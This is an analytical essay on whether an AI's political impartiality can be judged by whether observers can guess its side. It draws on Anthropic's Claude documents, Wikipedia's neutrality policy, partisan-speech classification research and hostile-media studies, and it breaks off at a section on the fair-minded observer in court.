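# Is an AI impartial if no observer can tell which side it is on?

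## What the standard says and where it comes from

A speaker passes the unclassifiability standard, a test of political impartiality, if an observer cannot tell from the speaker's words which political side the speaker is on. Encyclopedists and journalists held human writers to versions of this standard before anyone applied it to a chatbot. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now trains for something close to it. One goal stated in its post *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is that Claude should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

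### Anthropic's trait and the constitution

The sentence comes from a list of character traits, which are short first-person statements of how Anthropic would like the model to behave. Anthropic trains the model on them with reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that come closer to the traits so that similar responses become more likely. The post gives seven examples of traits related to politics that Anthropic has used since early 2024. In one of the others, Claude declines to write rhetoric for political advertising or propaganda, and in another it keeps its opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control to itself. Anthropic reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the trait about identification, so it is unknown how much of Claude's political conduct comes from it.

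Anthropic presents the trait as an aim, in a sentence that begins with "I try". It describes the whole process as experimental and says that it regularly revises the traits. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Anthropic never defines an impartial model in the post as one whose side nobody can identify, and it did not measure how often people could identify Claude's side. The evaluation in the same post compares the model's answers to mirrored requests from opposite sides.

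Two months later Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document that it uses in training and treats as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. The constitution has one paragraph on political and social topics, which does not include the trait's wording. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". The 2025 post has almost the same phrase without "rightly". The added word matters for the unclassifiability standard because a reader who trusts Claude because they cannot work out its side might be mistaken. If so, their trust would still count as success under the 2025 phrase but not under the constitution's.

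In the rest of the paragraph, Askell and colleagues say that Claude should lean towards balanced information and generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. They also ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and for multiple perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. This seems to imply that where the evidence has settled a question, Claude should give the answer even if one party dislikes it.

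All of this is a default, and operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can switch the balance off, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. An observer who saw Claude only in such a product could immediately tell which side it was on, but would learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. Askell and colleagues also admit that their intention for Claude's ethical outlook is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". They aim instead for value judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with.

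Anthropic's later statements emphasise how Claude treats viewpoints. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes the principle as treating different political views with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. It attributes the principle to the constitution, where the nearest term in the political paragraph is "even-handed". This description does not mention an observer trying to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Anthropic has not disowned that trait, however. The April post lists character training among the ways the company instils the principle, and refers readers to the 2025 post for details.

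### Sanger's reader test

The standard dates back to at least November 2000, when Larry Sanger, a philosopher who was setting up an online encyclopedia called Nupedia, wrote its editorial policy. In a section on lack of bias, he asked whether a reader would find it difficult or impossible to determine the author's view. He also required an article to mention the opposing views that any significant minority of experts or concerned parties took seriously. Every party to the controversy had to be able to judge that the article presented its views fairly, or as fairly as the presence of the other views allowed.

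Nupedia's successor, Wikipedia, adopted an altered version of the policy that emphasized agreement. The original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, by co-founder Jimmy Wales, calls for writing that both supporters and opponents of an idea can accept, or at least those who are "essentially rational people". The motive was partly practical. People of nearly every opinion would edit the same articles, and if each insisted on asserting the truth as they saw it, the editing would never end. So the editors agreed to describe disputes without taking part in them.

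Wales wrote that an encyclopedia article should not argue that laissez-faire capitalism is the best social system, and added in brackets that he happened to believe it was. Anyone who reads that page knows which side he is on, but he evidently thought he could still write a neutral article about capitalism, because he wanted the article to be neutral, not its author. The longer version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy includes a warning that an author's stance can show through the choice or order of facts, even when every sentence is factual. Rebutting one side's arguments point by point while setting them out makes that side look worse than putting the rebuttals in a separate section.

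Sanger (2015) gave the fullest account in an essay on neutrality for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Under his definition, a neutral text on a disputed topic must take no position on the dispute, present each main view as sympathetically as it can given that it must do the same for the competing views, and give each view an equitable but not necessarily equal amount of space. After the definition, the essay lists principles that the definition "more or less" implies and that may have exceptions. The first is the reader test: if a text is neutral on an issue, nobody can reliably tell which side its author is on.

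If neutrality implies that readers cannot tell the author's side, then a text whose author's side they can tell is probably not neutral. But a text that hides its author's side is not necessarily neutral, because it could do so by being vague or by leaving out every important argument, and it would then fail Sanger's second and third requirements. Sanger himself found the reader test too weak to settle how much space each view should get. He thought an article on measles vaccination could pass the test whether it gave the minority view space in proportion to its following or half the article, and he had to appeal to the article's purpose to choose between them.

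Sanger wanted the author's view to be invisible so that readers could reach their own conclusions. He argues that neutral writing respects their intellectual autonomy, because readers who find no clue to the "right" answer have to rely on their own reasoning. In its 2025 post, Anthropic reasons similarly that a model which argues more persuasively for one side, even subtly, fails to respect the user's independence.

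Sanger first treated the test as a consequence of neutrality and later as its definition. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, an essay calling for reform of Wikipedia, he writes that an article is neutral in the "original and ordinary" sense when it is impossible to tell what position its authors take on a controversy. He is criticizing Wikipedia's present policy, under which editors proportionately represent the significant views that reliable sources have published. Sanger objects that people with different worldviews disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so editors who settle those questions first have taken sides before they start writing. The objection has some force, but it also applies to his own approach. He accepts that no encyclopedia can cover every view, so somebody has to decide which ones to leave out.

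### Impartiality, neutrality and objectivity

Sanger was writing about neutrality. Anthropic's posts use "even-handed", "unbiased", "fair" and "neutral" almost interchangeably. That matters little in a company announcement, but it makes the standard hard to assess. Whether an AI is impartial is a narrower question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality quotes a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial in a given respect and with regard to a given group if their actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group benefit or suffer from them. The definition requires specifying both the respect and the group. A teacher may be impartial among pupils when marking their essays but favour one of them when casting the school play. For an AI that answers political questions, the actions are its answers, the group might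 be the supporters of two parties, and the respect might be how it weighs evidence or how willingly it helps. Impartiality in Gert's sense depends on what influences an action, not on other people's impressions of it.

Neutrality means taking no position on a disputed question in what one says or writes. Objectivity means reaching conclusions by evidence and method rather than by preference. For Sanger, neutrality is a standard for expression and objectivity is a state of mind, and a writer can have either without the other.

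Suppose two parties in a city disagree about whether a rise in the minimum wage has reduced employment, and a newspaper asks three economists to write about it. Anna analyses the payroll records by a method she chose in advance and reports that it did. She would have reported the opposite if the records had pointed that way. Her article is not neutral, but she has been objective, and impartial between the parties. Ben does the same analysis equally carefully and gets the same result. But he supports the party that raised the wage and knows the finding would embarrass it, so he leaves it out and submits a survey of the arguments on both sides. His article is neutral and his private conclusion is objective, but he has not been impartial, because his concern for which party would lose decided what he wrote. Carla has no interest in either party and is short of time, so she tosses a coin and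 reports the outcome as her verdict. She has been impartial in Gert's sense, because neither party's gain or loss influenced her, but she has not been objective.

A reader with only the three articles would probably guess that Anna opposes the wage rise, and would have no idea about Ben. In this case at least, the guess reflects how neutral the text is and misses the author's partiality. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise with real writers, or with AI systems, whose answers an observer can collect by the thousand.

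### What the standard leaves open

The short formulations of the standard leave out several things that people must settle before they can apply it, including who the observer is. Anthropic's trait uses the word "someone" and Sanger uses "the reader", but a casual user, a party activist and a computer program built to detect political leanings would differ in how well they guess and in the mistakes they make. Sanger warns that partisans may mistake a neutral text for one that is soft on their opponents, or even biased in the opponents' favour.

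It also matters how much the observer gets to see. A single answer reveals much less than a year of answers. Sanger argues that in news coverage of scientific studies, neutrality should be judged across the whole service, not article by article, since a report on one study cannot give every rival theory equal room. On that view, a single report is too little for an observer to judge from. The kind of question matters too. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. If Claude has a side, most users would have to infer it from explanations of policies and candidates, because they hardly ever ask how to vote.

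The observer also needs a set of sides to choose between. Anthropic's trait names two, conservative and liberal, in their American sense. A model that everyone recognised as a firm centrist would satisfy the trait as worded, and one that everyone recognised as libertarian perhaps would too. Neither would satisfy Sanger, who regards a moderate's positions as positions like any others. The result also depends on the country. Sanger thinks that an encyclopedia of American politics need not be biased if it takes a right to own firearms for granted, but that the same wording in an encyclopedia of British politics plainly would be.

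Neither Sanger nor Anthropic specifies how often an observer must guess the AI's side correctly before the AI fails the standard. An observer who chooses between two equally common sides without reading anything will be right about half the time, so an occasional correct guess does not show that the observer can tell which side the AI is on. Sanger allows for this with the word "reliably", but Anthropic's trait has no such qualification.

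However one fills these blanks, the standard raises two separate questions. The first is whether every AI that passes is impartial. If so, an AI whose side no observer can identify has shown that it is impartial. The second is whether every impartial AI passes. If so, an observer who can identify an AI's side has shown that it is partial. Ben's article gives a reason to doubt that passing guarantees impartiality, and Anna's gives a reason to doubt that impartiality guarantees passing. How serious each doubt is depends on how much the observer sees and how well the observer guesses.

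## Measuring how well an observer can guess

A guessing game can measure how well an observer can tell which side a speaker is on. In each round, a referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of two sides, picks a text by a speaker on that side, and shows it to the observer without the speaker's name. The observer then guesses the side. The observer's guessing advantage is the share of correct guesses over many rounds, minus one half.

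### The best possible guess

Suppose the members of a legislature use two names for the tax on inherited wealth. Democrats say "estate tax" 70% of the time and "death tax" 30% of the time, and Republicans do the opposite. An observer who hears one of the phrases should guess Democrat for "estate tax" and Republican for "death tax", and will be right 70% of the time. Greater skill would not improve on that, because each party uses the other's usual phrase 30% of the time.

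Statisticians measure the gap between the two sides' language with the total variation distance, or TV. They find it by taking the difference between the probabilities that each side produces a given text, ignoring the sign, then adding up these differences over every possible text and halving the total. Here the difference is 0.4 for each phrase, so TV is 0.4. The best possible observer is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, or 0.7. TV is 0 when both sides produce every text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both.

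In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the formula for a related problem, telling human essays from AI-written ones. For each text, the best observer picks the source more likely to have produced it, and so errs only when the text came from the less likely source. The overlap between the sources is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and the observer's error rate is half the overlap. In the tax example, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the error rate is 0.3. A more skilful observer gets closer to this minimum error rate, but only more or different evidence can change it.

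An experiment with real readers therefore gives only a lower bound on the difference between the two sides' texts. If readers guess correctly 60% of the time, the difference is at least 0.2. If they do no better than chance, the texts may be identical, or the readers may have missed a difference.

The coin must also be fair, because otherwise an observer can score well by always guessing the more likely side. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, trained a program to guess the party of members of Congress from single questions they asked at committee hearings. For the House oversight committee it was right 72% of the time, but always guessing Republican would have scored 70%, because Republicans had asked 70% of the questions. For the veterans' affairs committees it was right 61% of the time, while always guessing the larger party would have scored 50%, so the program had learned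 much more from the questions there.

Across all committees, the program was right 59% of the time, against a baseline of about 52%. General-purpose language models without special training did no better than the baseline on a sample of the same material. When Rudra and colleagues left speakers' names in the transcripts, the trained program's accuracy rose to 92%, probably because it had learned to associate politicians' names with their parties. A referee testing a chatbot would likewise have to hide the chatbot's name, or observers might guess from its maker's reputation.

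### Guessing the party of a member of Congress

Speeches in Congress are well suited to testing how well an observer can guess a speaker's side, because each member has a known party and the official record goes back well over a century. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) defines partisanship as how easily an observer could infer a speaker's party from what the speaker says.

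They split the speeches from 1873 to 2016 into two-word phrases, dropping procedural language and very rare phrases. That left 508,352 distinct phrases, which 7,732 speakers had used a total of 287 million times. Their model treats a speech as a series of independent draws from this vocabulary, ignoring word order and any connection between one phrase and the next. The chance of drawing each phrase depends on the speaker's party and on characteristics such as state, region, gender and chamber, so that recognising a speaker as a Southerner doesn't count as guessing their party.

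The imaginary observer knows all these probabilities and starts out thinking the two parties equally likely. A one-minute speech contains about 33 of the phrases. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that the observer would correctly guess the speaker's party from such a speech 54% of the time in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, but 73% in 2007–09.

These figures are the average probability that the observer assigns to the speaker's true party, which is not quite the same as how often the observer's best guess is right. In the tax example, the observer is always 70% sure of one party and is right 70% of the time, so the average probability on the true party is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The success rate of the best guess is never lower than this average, and a little algebra also gives an upper limit. In the researchers' model, the best guess would be right between 54% and 64% of the time for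 1873–75 and between 73% and 84% for 2007–09.

Most of the rise came from how the parties talked about a given topic rather than which topics they chose. That makes the result more relevant to chatbots, whose users usually choose the topic. Gentzkow and colleagues are not certain why the change happened when it did. But it began with the 1994 election, when the Republicans campaigned on the Contract with America and consultants such as Frank Luntz were working out which phrases persuaded voters.

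Party differences in congressional votes fell from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and then rose, while differences in speech stayed small and nearly constant until the 1990s. An observer in the 1870s would have struggled to identify a member's party from a short speech, even though the parties voted quite differently.

Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün's *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (2022) found a similar rise using a model fitted without party labels. The model places senators along a line according to how their wording differs on shared topics. The two parties' averages moved apart rapidly from the early 1990s until about 2010, then drew slightly closer. The speeches came from a database that Gentzkow and colleagues had compiled, so the agreement supports their method more than their data.

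### Finding a side in noise

A careless version of the game can show partisanship where there is none. The vocabulary has half a million phrases, and many come up only once or twice in a session of Congress. A phrase spoken only once has come from only one party, so a program that learns from the raw counts will treat it as a perfect clue. Gentzkow and colleagues call this finite-sample bias. It is worst when there is little speech compared with the size of the vocabulary.

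Assigning parties to speakers at random and running the analysis again showed how large the error in the standard estimate was. With random assignment, no phrase has any real connection with party, so a sound measure should give 50%. The standard estimate came out far above 50%, and it rose and fell over the years in much the same way as the estimate from the real data. Anyone who trusted the standard estimate from the real data would have concluded that congressional language was no more partisan in recent years than in the past.

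Gentzkow and colleagues corrected the bias in two ways. One method estimates which phrases go with which party using everyone except the speaker in question. The other, which they prefer, shrinks each phrase's association with a party towards zero unless the data support it strongly. When parties were assigned at random, both methods gave results close to 50%.

Measured accuracy also depends on how a researcher tests the program. Sapiro-Gheiler (2018), in *Read My Lips*, trained four kinds of classifier to guess senators' parties from everything they said on the Senate floor during a two-year session. Three were tested on data held back from training and were right 73%, 75% and 90% of the time. The fourth was right 98% of the time, but its training data included the senators it was classifying.

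Accuracy also tended to fall when Sapiro-Gheiler applied a classifier to sessions further away in time. Some classifiers did worse than chance, perhaps because words once used more by one party had come to be used more by the other. For example, Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that the phrase "American people" leaned Democratic in 2007–08 and Republican in 2015–16.

Someone building a program to detect an AI's side would need to test it with shuffled labels and on fresh answers too. Otherwise, the program could report a side for a chatbot whose answers contain no trace of one.

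### Which cues give a side away

Counting phrases shows that the parties differ, but reveals little about what a listener notices. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues behind slant in more than 400,000 episodes from six US stations between 2013 and early 2025. They had the language model GPT-4o rate five-minute segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), then trained a smaller network on those ratings to score the rest. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

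Eight yes-or-no cues explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. The strongest was whether a segment reinforced a party's views. Other things equal, a segment that reinforced Republican views scored 17 points more conservative, and one that reinforced Democratic views scored 10 points more liberal. Criticising a party's views or blaming its politicians shifted the score 7 to 9 points towards the other party. Inflammatory language shifted it by about 1 point, and a focus on fact-based reporting made almost no difference. If chatbots are like television in this respect, a calm and factual tone would do little to hide the side of a chatbot whose answers supported one party's views.

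The ratings record perceived slant, not guesses about a known party. GPT-4o supplied both the ratings and the cues, so some of the fit may reflect its own tendencies. But the pattern for the six cues about praise, criticism and blame held when Dutta and colleagues used human labels.

They also tested a detector trained on congressional speech. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with legislators' known positions but at only 0.225 with human ratings of television segments. A detector trained on politicians' speech might do just as badly on a chatbot's explanations, in which case its failure to find a side would be very weak evidence that the explanations don't favor one.

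The three broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, stayed close to 50 throughout. They used less partisan language on every topic, but they gave about three-quarters of their airtime to crime and miscellaneous subjects, which were the least partisan topics on every station. An evaluator could make a chatbot look equally neutral by asking it mostly about uncontroversial subjects.

### How small leaks add up

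A guess that is right 54% of the time is of little use to someone reading a single answer, but combining such guesses over many answers can make an observer much more accurate. Suppose the observer can guess a chatbot's side with 54% accuracy from each answer, and that the answers are independent, meaning that for a chatbot on a given side, one misleading answer doesn't change the chance that the next will mislead. The observer guesses from each answer and goes with the majority.

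Over 101 answers, the observer can expect about 54.5 correct guesses, four more than by chance, while luck typically shifts the total by about five either way. A majority vote of the guesses is right about 79% of the time. Over 1,001 answers, the expected surplus is 40 and luck typically shifts the total by only about 16, so the majority vote is right about 99% of the time. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of answers, but the typical shift from luck grows only with the square root of that number. To keep the majority vote's accuracy below 60% over 1,001 answers, the chatbot would have to keep the observer's accuracy on each guess to about 50.4%.

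In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if two sources of text differ at all, the total variation distance between sets of independent samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows.

Small clues add up in practice too. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments in forums on general topics. Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.61 from a user's comments in one forum and 0.80 when the researchers pooled its guesses across forums.

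The best pooling method used only the texts GPT-4o was most confident about. On the texts it was least confident about, GPT-4o did no better than chance. An average can hide this unevenness. Suppose 92 of every 100 answers from a chatbot reveal nothing and the other eight reveal its side completely. An observer's guesses would be right only 54% of the time on average, but an observer who can recognise the revealing answers could identify the side with 99% reliability after about 50 answers, while a majority vote that counted every answer equally would need about 1,000.

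The weak point in these calculations is the assumption of independence. To check their labels, Lee and colleagues asked five people to guess Reddit users' parties from samples of their comments. Individually they were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. Five equally accurate but independent guessers would have reached about 97%. These five read the same comments, and presumably some comments misled several of them at once. A chatbot's answers can also be dependent. If it gives the same stock paragraph about abortion a thousand times, an observer learns nothing from the copies after the first. Schnell notes that extra text can never increase the best possible observer's error, but it need not reduce that error to zero.

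The same chatbot could therefore pass with a user who asks it one question about tax and fail with a researcher who collects thousands of varied answers.

### The same game in research on fairness

Computer scientists studying discrimination were using a version of this game by 2014. Many of them start from statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which requires each verdict to be equally common in every group. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, knowing that an applicant was hired doesn't help an observer guess the applicant's sex. Parity can reduce accuracy when the groups differ in whatever the employer is trying to predict.

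*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connected guessing to American employment law. Disparate impact occurs when a selection process that appears neutral has widely different outcomes for different groups. Under the federal employment regulator's rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is no more than 80% of the majority's. In the paper's example, Alice hires people with an algorithm that does not use their sex, and Bob has to check it without seeing how it works. Bob tries to predict each applicant's sex from the rest of the data. If he cannot, the algorithm is fair "with respect to Bob".

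Bob's score is his balanced error rate, the average of his error rates on the two groups, so he gains nothing by always guessing the larger group. A data set is fair to a given degree if every possible classifier has a balanced error rate above a set level. This definition covers classifiers that nobody has built yet, so it is much stronger than a report that some particular observer failed.

An observer can guess poorly even when the unfairness is large. Suppose an employer hires 50% of men and 40% of women, exactly at the 80% line. An observer who sees only the decisions and guesses "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected has a balanced error rate of 45%. If the employer instead hires 10% of men and 1% of women, the same method's error rate is 45.5%. The guesses are slightly worse, although men are now ten times as likely as women to get the job. Feldman and colleagues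 acknowledge that their guarantee weakens to nothing as the selection rate approaches zero. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse 10% of requests from one party's supporters and 1% from the other's, and whether it refused a single request would still be a poor clue to who was asking.

In these examples the observer guesses a fact about the person a decision affects, rather than about the speaker, as under the unclassifiability standard. The mathematics is the same, but statistical parity does not directly measure whether the employer has a side.

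Researchers began using the guesser to train the system as well as to test it. Edwards and Storkey proposed this adversarial training for statistical parity in 2016, and Madras, Creager and colleagues developed it further in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). In their method, an encoder turns each person's record into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the numbers to predict an outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess the person's group.

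Training alternates between two steps. First, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier change to predict the outcome better and make the adversary's guesses worse. Then the encoder and classifier stay fixed while the adversary learns to guess better. The researchers choose a weight that determines how much predictive accuracy to give up for concealment. If training succeeds, the numbers the encoder produces still help to predict repayment but no longer help much to identify the group.

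Madras and colleagues proved that no classifier using those numbers can produce a disparity larger than the best possible adversary's score. If a classifier approved one group more often than the other, an adversary could use its verdicts as guesses about the group, and the adversary's score would equal the disparity. The guarantee depends on having the best adversary. A weak one can miss traits that a stronger one would find, which makes the numbers look fairer than they are.

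In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the classifier's output instead of its internal numbers, and suggested that a simple adversary could sometimes be enough. Madras and colleagues wanted a strong adversary with access to the internal numbers, because later users of those numbers could not find anything it had missed. People who read a chatbot's answers are closer to Zhang's adversary, since they see the output and not the internal numbers. Anthropic's character training rewards answers that match a written trait, rather than answers that defeat a trained guesser.

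### What a guess about an AI is right about

Cryptographers use the strictest version of this test. An attacker submits two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form, and guesses which it is. The encryption scheme passes if no attacker with feasible computing power can do more than negligibly better than chance. "Negligibly" means that as the security setting rises, usually along with the length of the key, the attacker's advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that setting. Even combining a large but feasible number of encrypted messages would not give the attacker a useful advantage, whereas an observer who guesses correctly 54% of the time can gain one by combining many guesses.

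The cryptographic standard is also more lenient in one respect, since it considers only attackers with a feasible amount of computing time. The encrypted text may still contain everything an attacker with unlimited time would need to recover the message.

A chatbot could hardly meet such a standard, but a more basic problem is deciding what would make a guess about its side right. The attacker's guess is right if it names the message the scheme encrypted, and a guess about a member of Congress is right if it names the member's party. A chatbot does not belong to a party or vote in elections, so someone has to choose a criterion before a referee can mark "liberal" right or wrong. The formula has a similar problem, because it compares the texts of two sides and a single chatbot supplies only one body of text.

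One answer is that the referee could call a model liberal if its writing resembles that of liberal partisans more than that of conservative ones. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises work of this kind by Röttger and colleagues, who had models write about debated issues in English and found that the models aligned closely with US Democrats.

But similar texts can have different origins. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, largely because their wording was predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%, even though an AI had now contributed to the essays. The predictable wording was real, but it was poor evidence of who had written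 the text. A chatbot might likewise share a phrase with Democrats because both took it from medical journals.

Another way to define a model's side is by the party it votes with. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to vote for or against real parliamentary motions, then placed the models on the same map as the political parties. One axis runs from the economic left to the right, and the other covers social and cultural questions.

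This label is more definite, but it may depend on how the researcher asks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models shifted their stances to suit the wording of the question and, more strongly, the ideology the user claimed to hold. Their answers varied less between runs in multiple-choice format than in open text. A forced vote may therefore give a stable label that has little to do with what users normally read. It would at least allow a proper game, in which observers read many models' ordinary answers and try to guess how each model voted.

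A researcher could also look for the label inside the model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, a score along this direction ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. Tam also found that the direction affects what the model writes. But a model needs some way of representing partisanship to recognise it in other people's writing, so finding the direction does not show which side, if either, the model is on.

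The last option uses no true label and is based only on how observers divide. The model passes if as many people call it conservative as call it liberal. With 100 readers, an even split could arise because all of them are guessing at random. It could also arise because the 50 Democrats are all certain that the model is conservative and the 50 Republicans are all certain that it is liberal, so every reader believes they can tell which side it is on. In that case, the result would change if the referee recruited more readers from one party.

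A single model could get different labels from these methods. It might vote with a left-wing party when forced to choose, write in a way that resembles neither side, and split its readers evenly over which side it is on. An observer who called it left-wing would be right only about its votes. Those votes would not show that it was partial in Gert's sense, because a judge who votes in every election also has a side but may still decide cases without regard to which party gains.

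## Who the observer is and which sides they choose between

Two people can read the same text and be equally sure of opposite conclusions about which side its author is on. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) demonstrated this with television news. In what psychologists now call the hostile media effect, people with strong views tend to see coverage as biased against them, even when others find it even-handed.

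### Two audiences for the same broadcasts

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces moved into that part of the city. American networks spent days discussing how far Israel was to blame. Vallone and colleagues showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The students rated it from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour), with 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7.

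The students also guessed the personal views of the programmes' editors, which is very close to the guess an observer makes under the unclassifiability standard. They had all watched the same tape, but on a similar nine-point scale the pro-Arab students put the editors at 6.9, on Israel's side, and the pro-Israeli students put them at 3.8, against Israel.

Part of the disagreement was about what the tape contained. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16% and 57%. But the two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences. Someone who believes that the truth lies almost entirely with one side will think an account that puts it in the middle is unfair, even if they describe the account accurately. A chatbot might reduce disagreement about what it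 said by writing more clearly, but that would not reduce disagreement about where the truth lies.

Within both partisan groups, students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view, because of the less knowledgeable among them. The better-informed neutral students' ratings were about midway between those of the two partisan groups. Vallone and colleagues did not conclude that these students were right, and warned that Americans who called themselves neutral might have been more pro-Israeli than they realised.

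The effect also seems to occur only when the audience cares about the subject. In a telephone survey of 160 voters three days before the 1980 presidential election, 66% thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed people specific campaign articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants still felt strongly about either candidate. A chatbot could therefore seem neutral on zoning but draw complaints from both sides about Gaza, even if it handled both topics the same way.

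### How a warning changes the guess

People may also judge a chatbot by what they have heard about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT over three rounds. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful.

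Before the conversation, some Democratic and Republican participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources from the opposing party. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to oppose.

Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both warnings made this belief more common in both parties, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The stronger warning also reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

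Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so ChatGPT probably replied to them somewhat differently. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the Beirut study for the claim that people read opposite sides into identical words. But it shows that a short message can change which side people think a chatbot is on.

### What 10,000 Americans saw in anonymous answers

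In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall removed this influence by hiding the models' names. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 contested topics, including school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations. They judged whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction. A model's score was the average of these judgments.

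*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second-largest perceived slant to the left. According to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, and xAI's Grok came out as the most left-slanted.

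The hostile media effect cannot explain this pattern by itself, because it would have led Democrats to rate the answers as right-wing. In the later run, they still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models.

One likely reason is that Americans largely agree on which opinions count as left-wing. In *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026), a representative sample of 508 people placed statements of political opinion on a scale from liberal to conservative. Individual placements were noisy but largely consistent from person to person, even for opinions far from their own and regardless of who was said to have expressed them. Readers can evidently agree on which way an answer leans and still disagree about how far from fair it is.

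Respondents' impressions were the only measure of slant, and there was no separate label to check them against. Hall defends this by arguing that contested questions of value have no correct answer. He also accepts that users may find a factually wrong answer neutral.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to be neutral. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers, particularly if they were Republicans, and thought them better. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw its answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided. Neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides".

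These instructions change what users read, but they do not alter the trained model. Whatever produced the original slant is presumably still there when the instructions are removed.

Using a program as the observer would avoid the cost of surveying thousands of people, but programs are biased too. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that AI models frequently classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An evaluator who relied on such models could judge a neutral chatbot to be left-leaning and miss almost every far-right one. Hall adds that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

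### The fair-minded observer in court

Real observers disagree, so one option is to imagine a better one, as courts do when someone claims that a judge appears biased. In *Porter v Magill* (2002), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, adopted the test of whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias.

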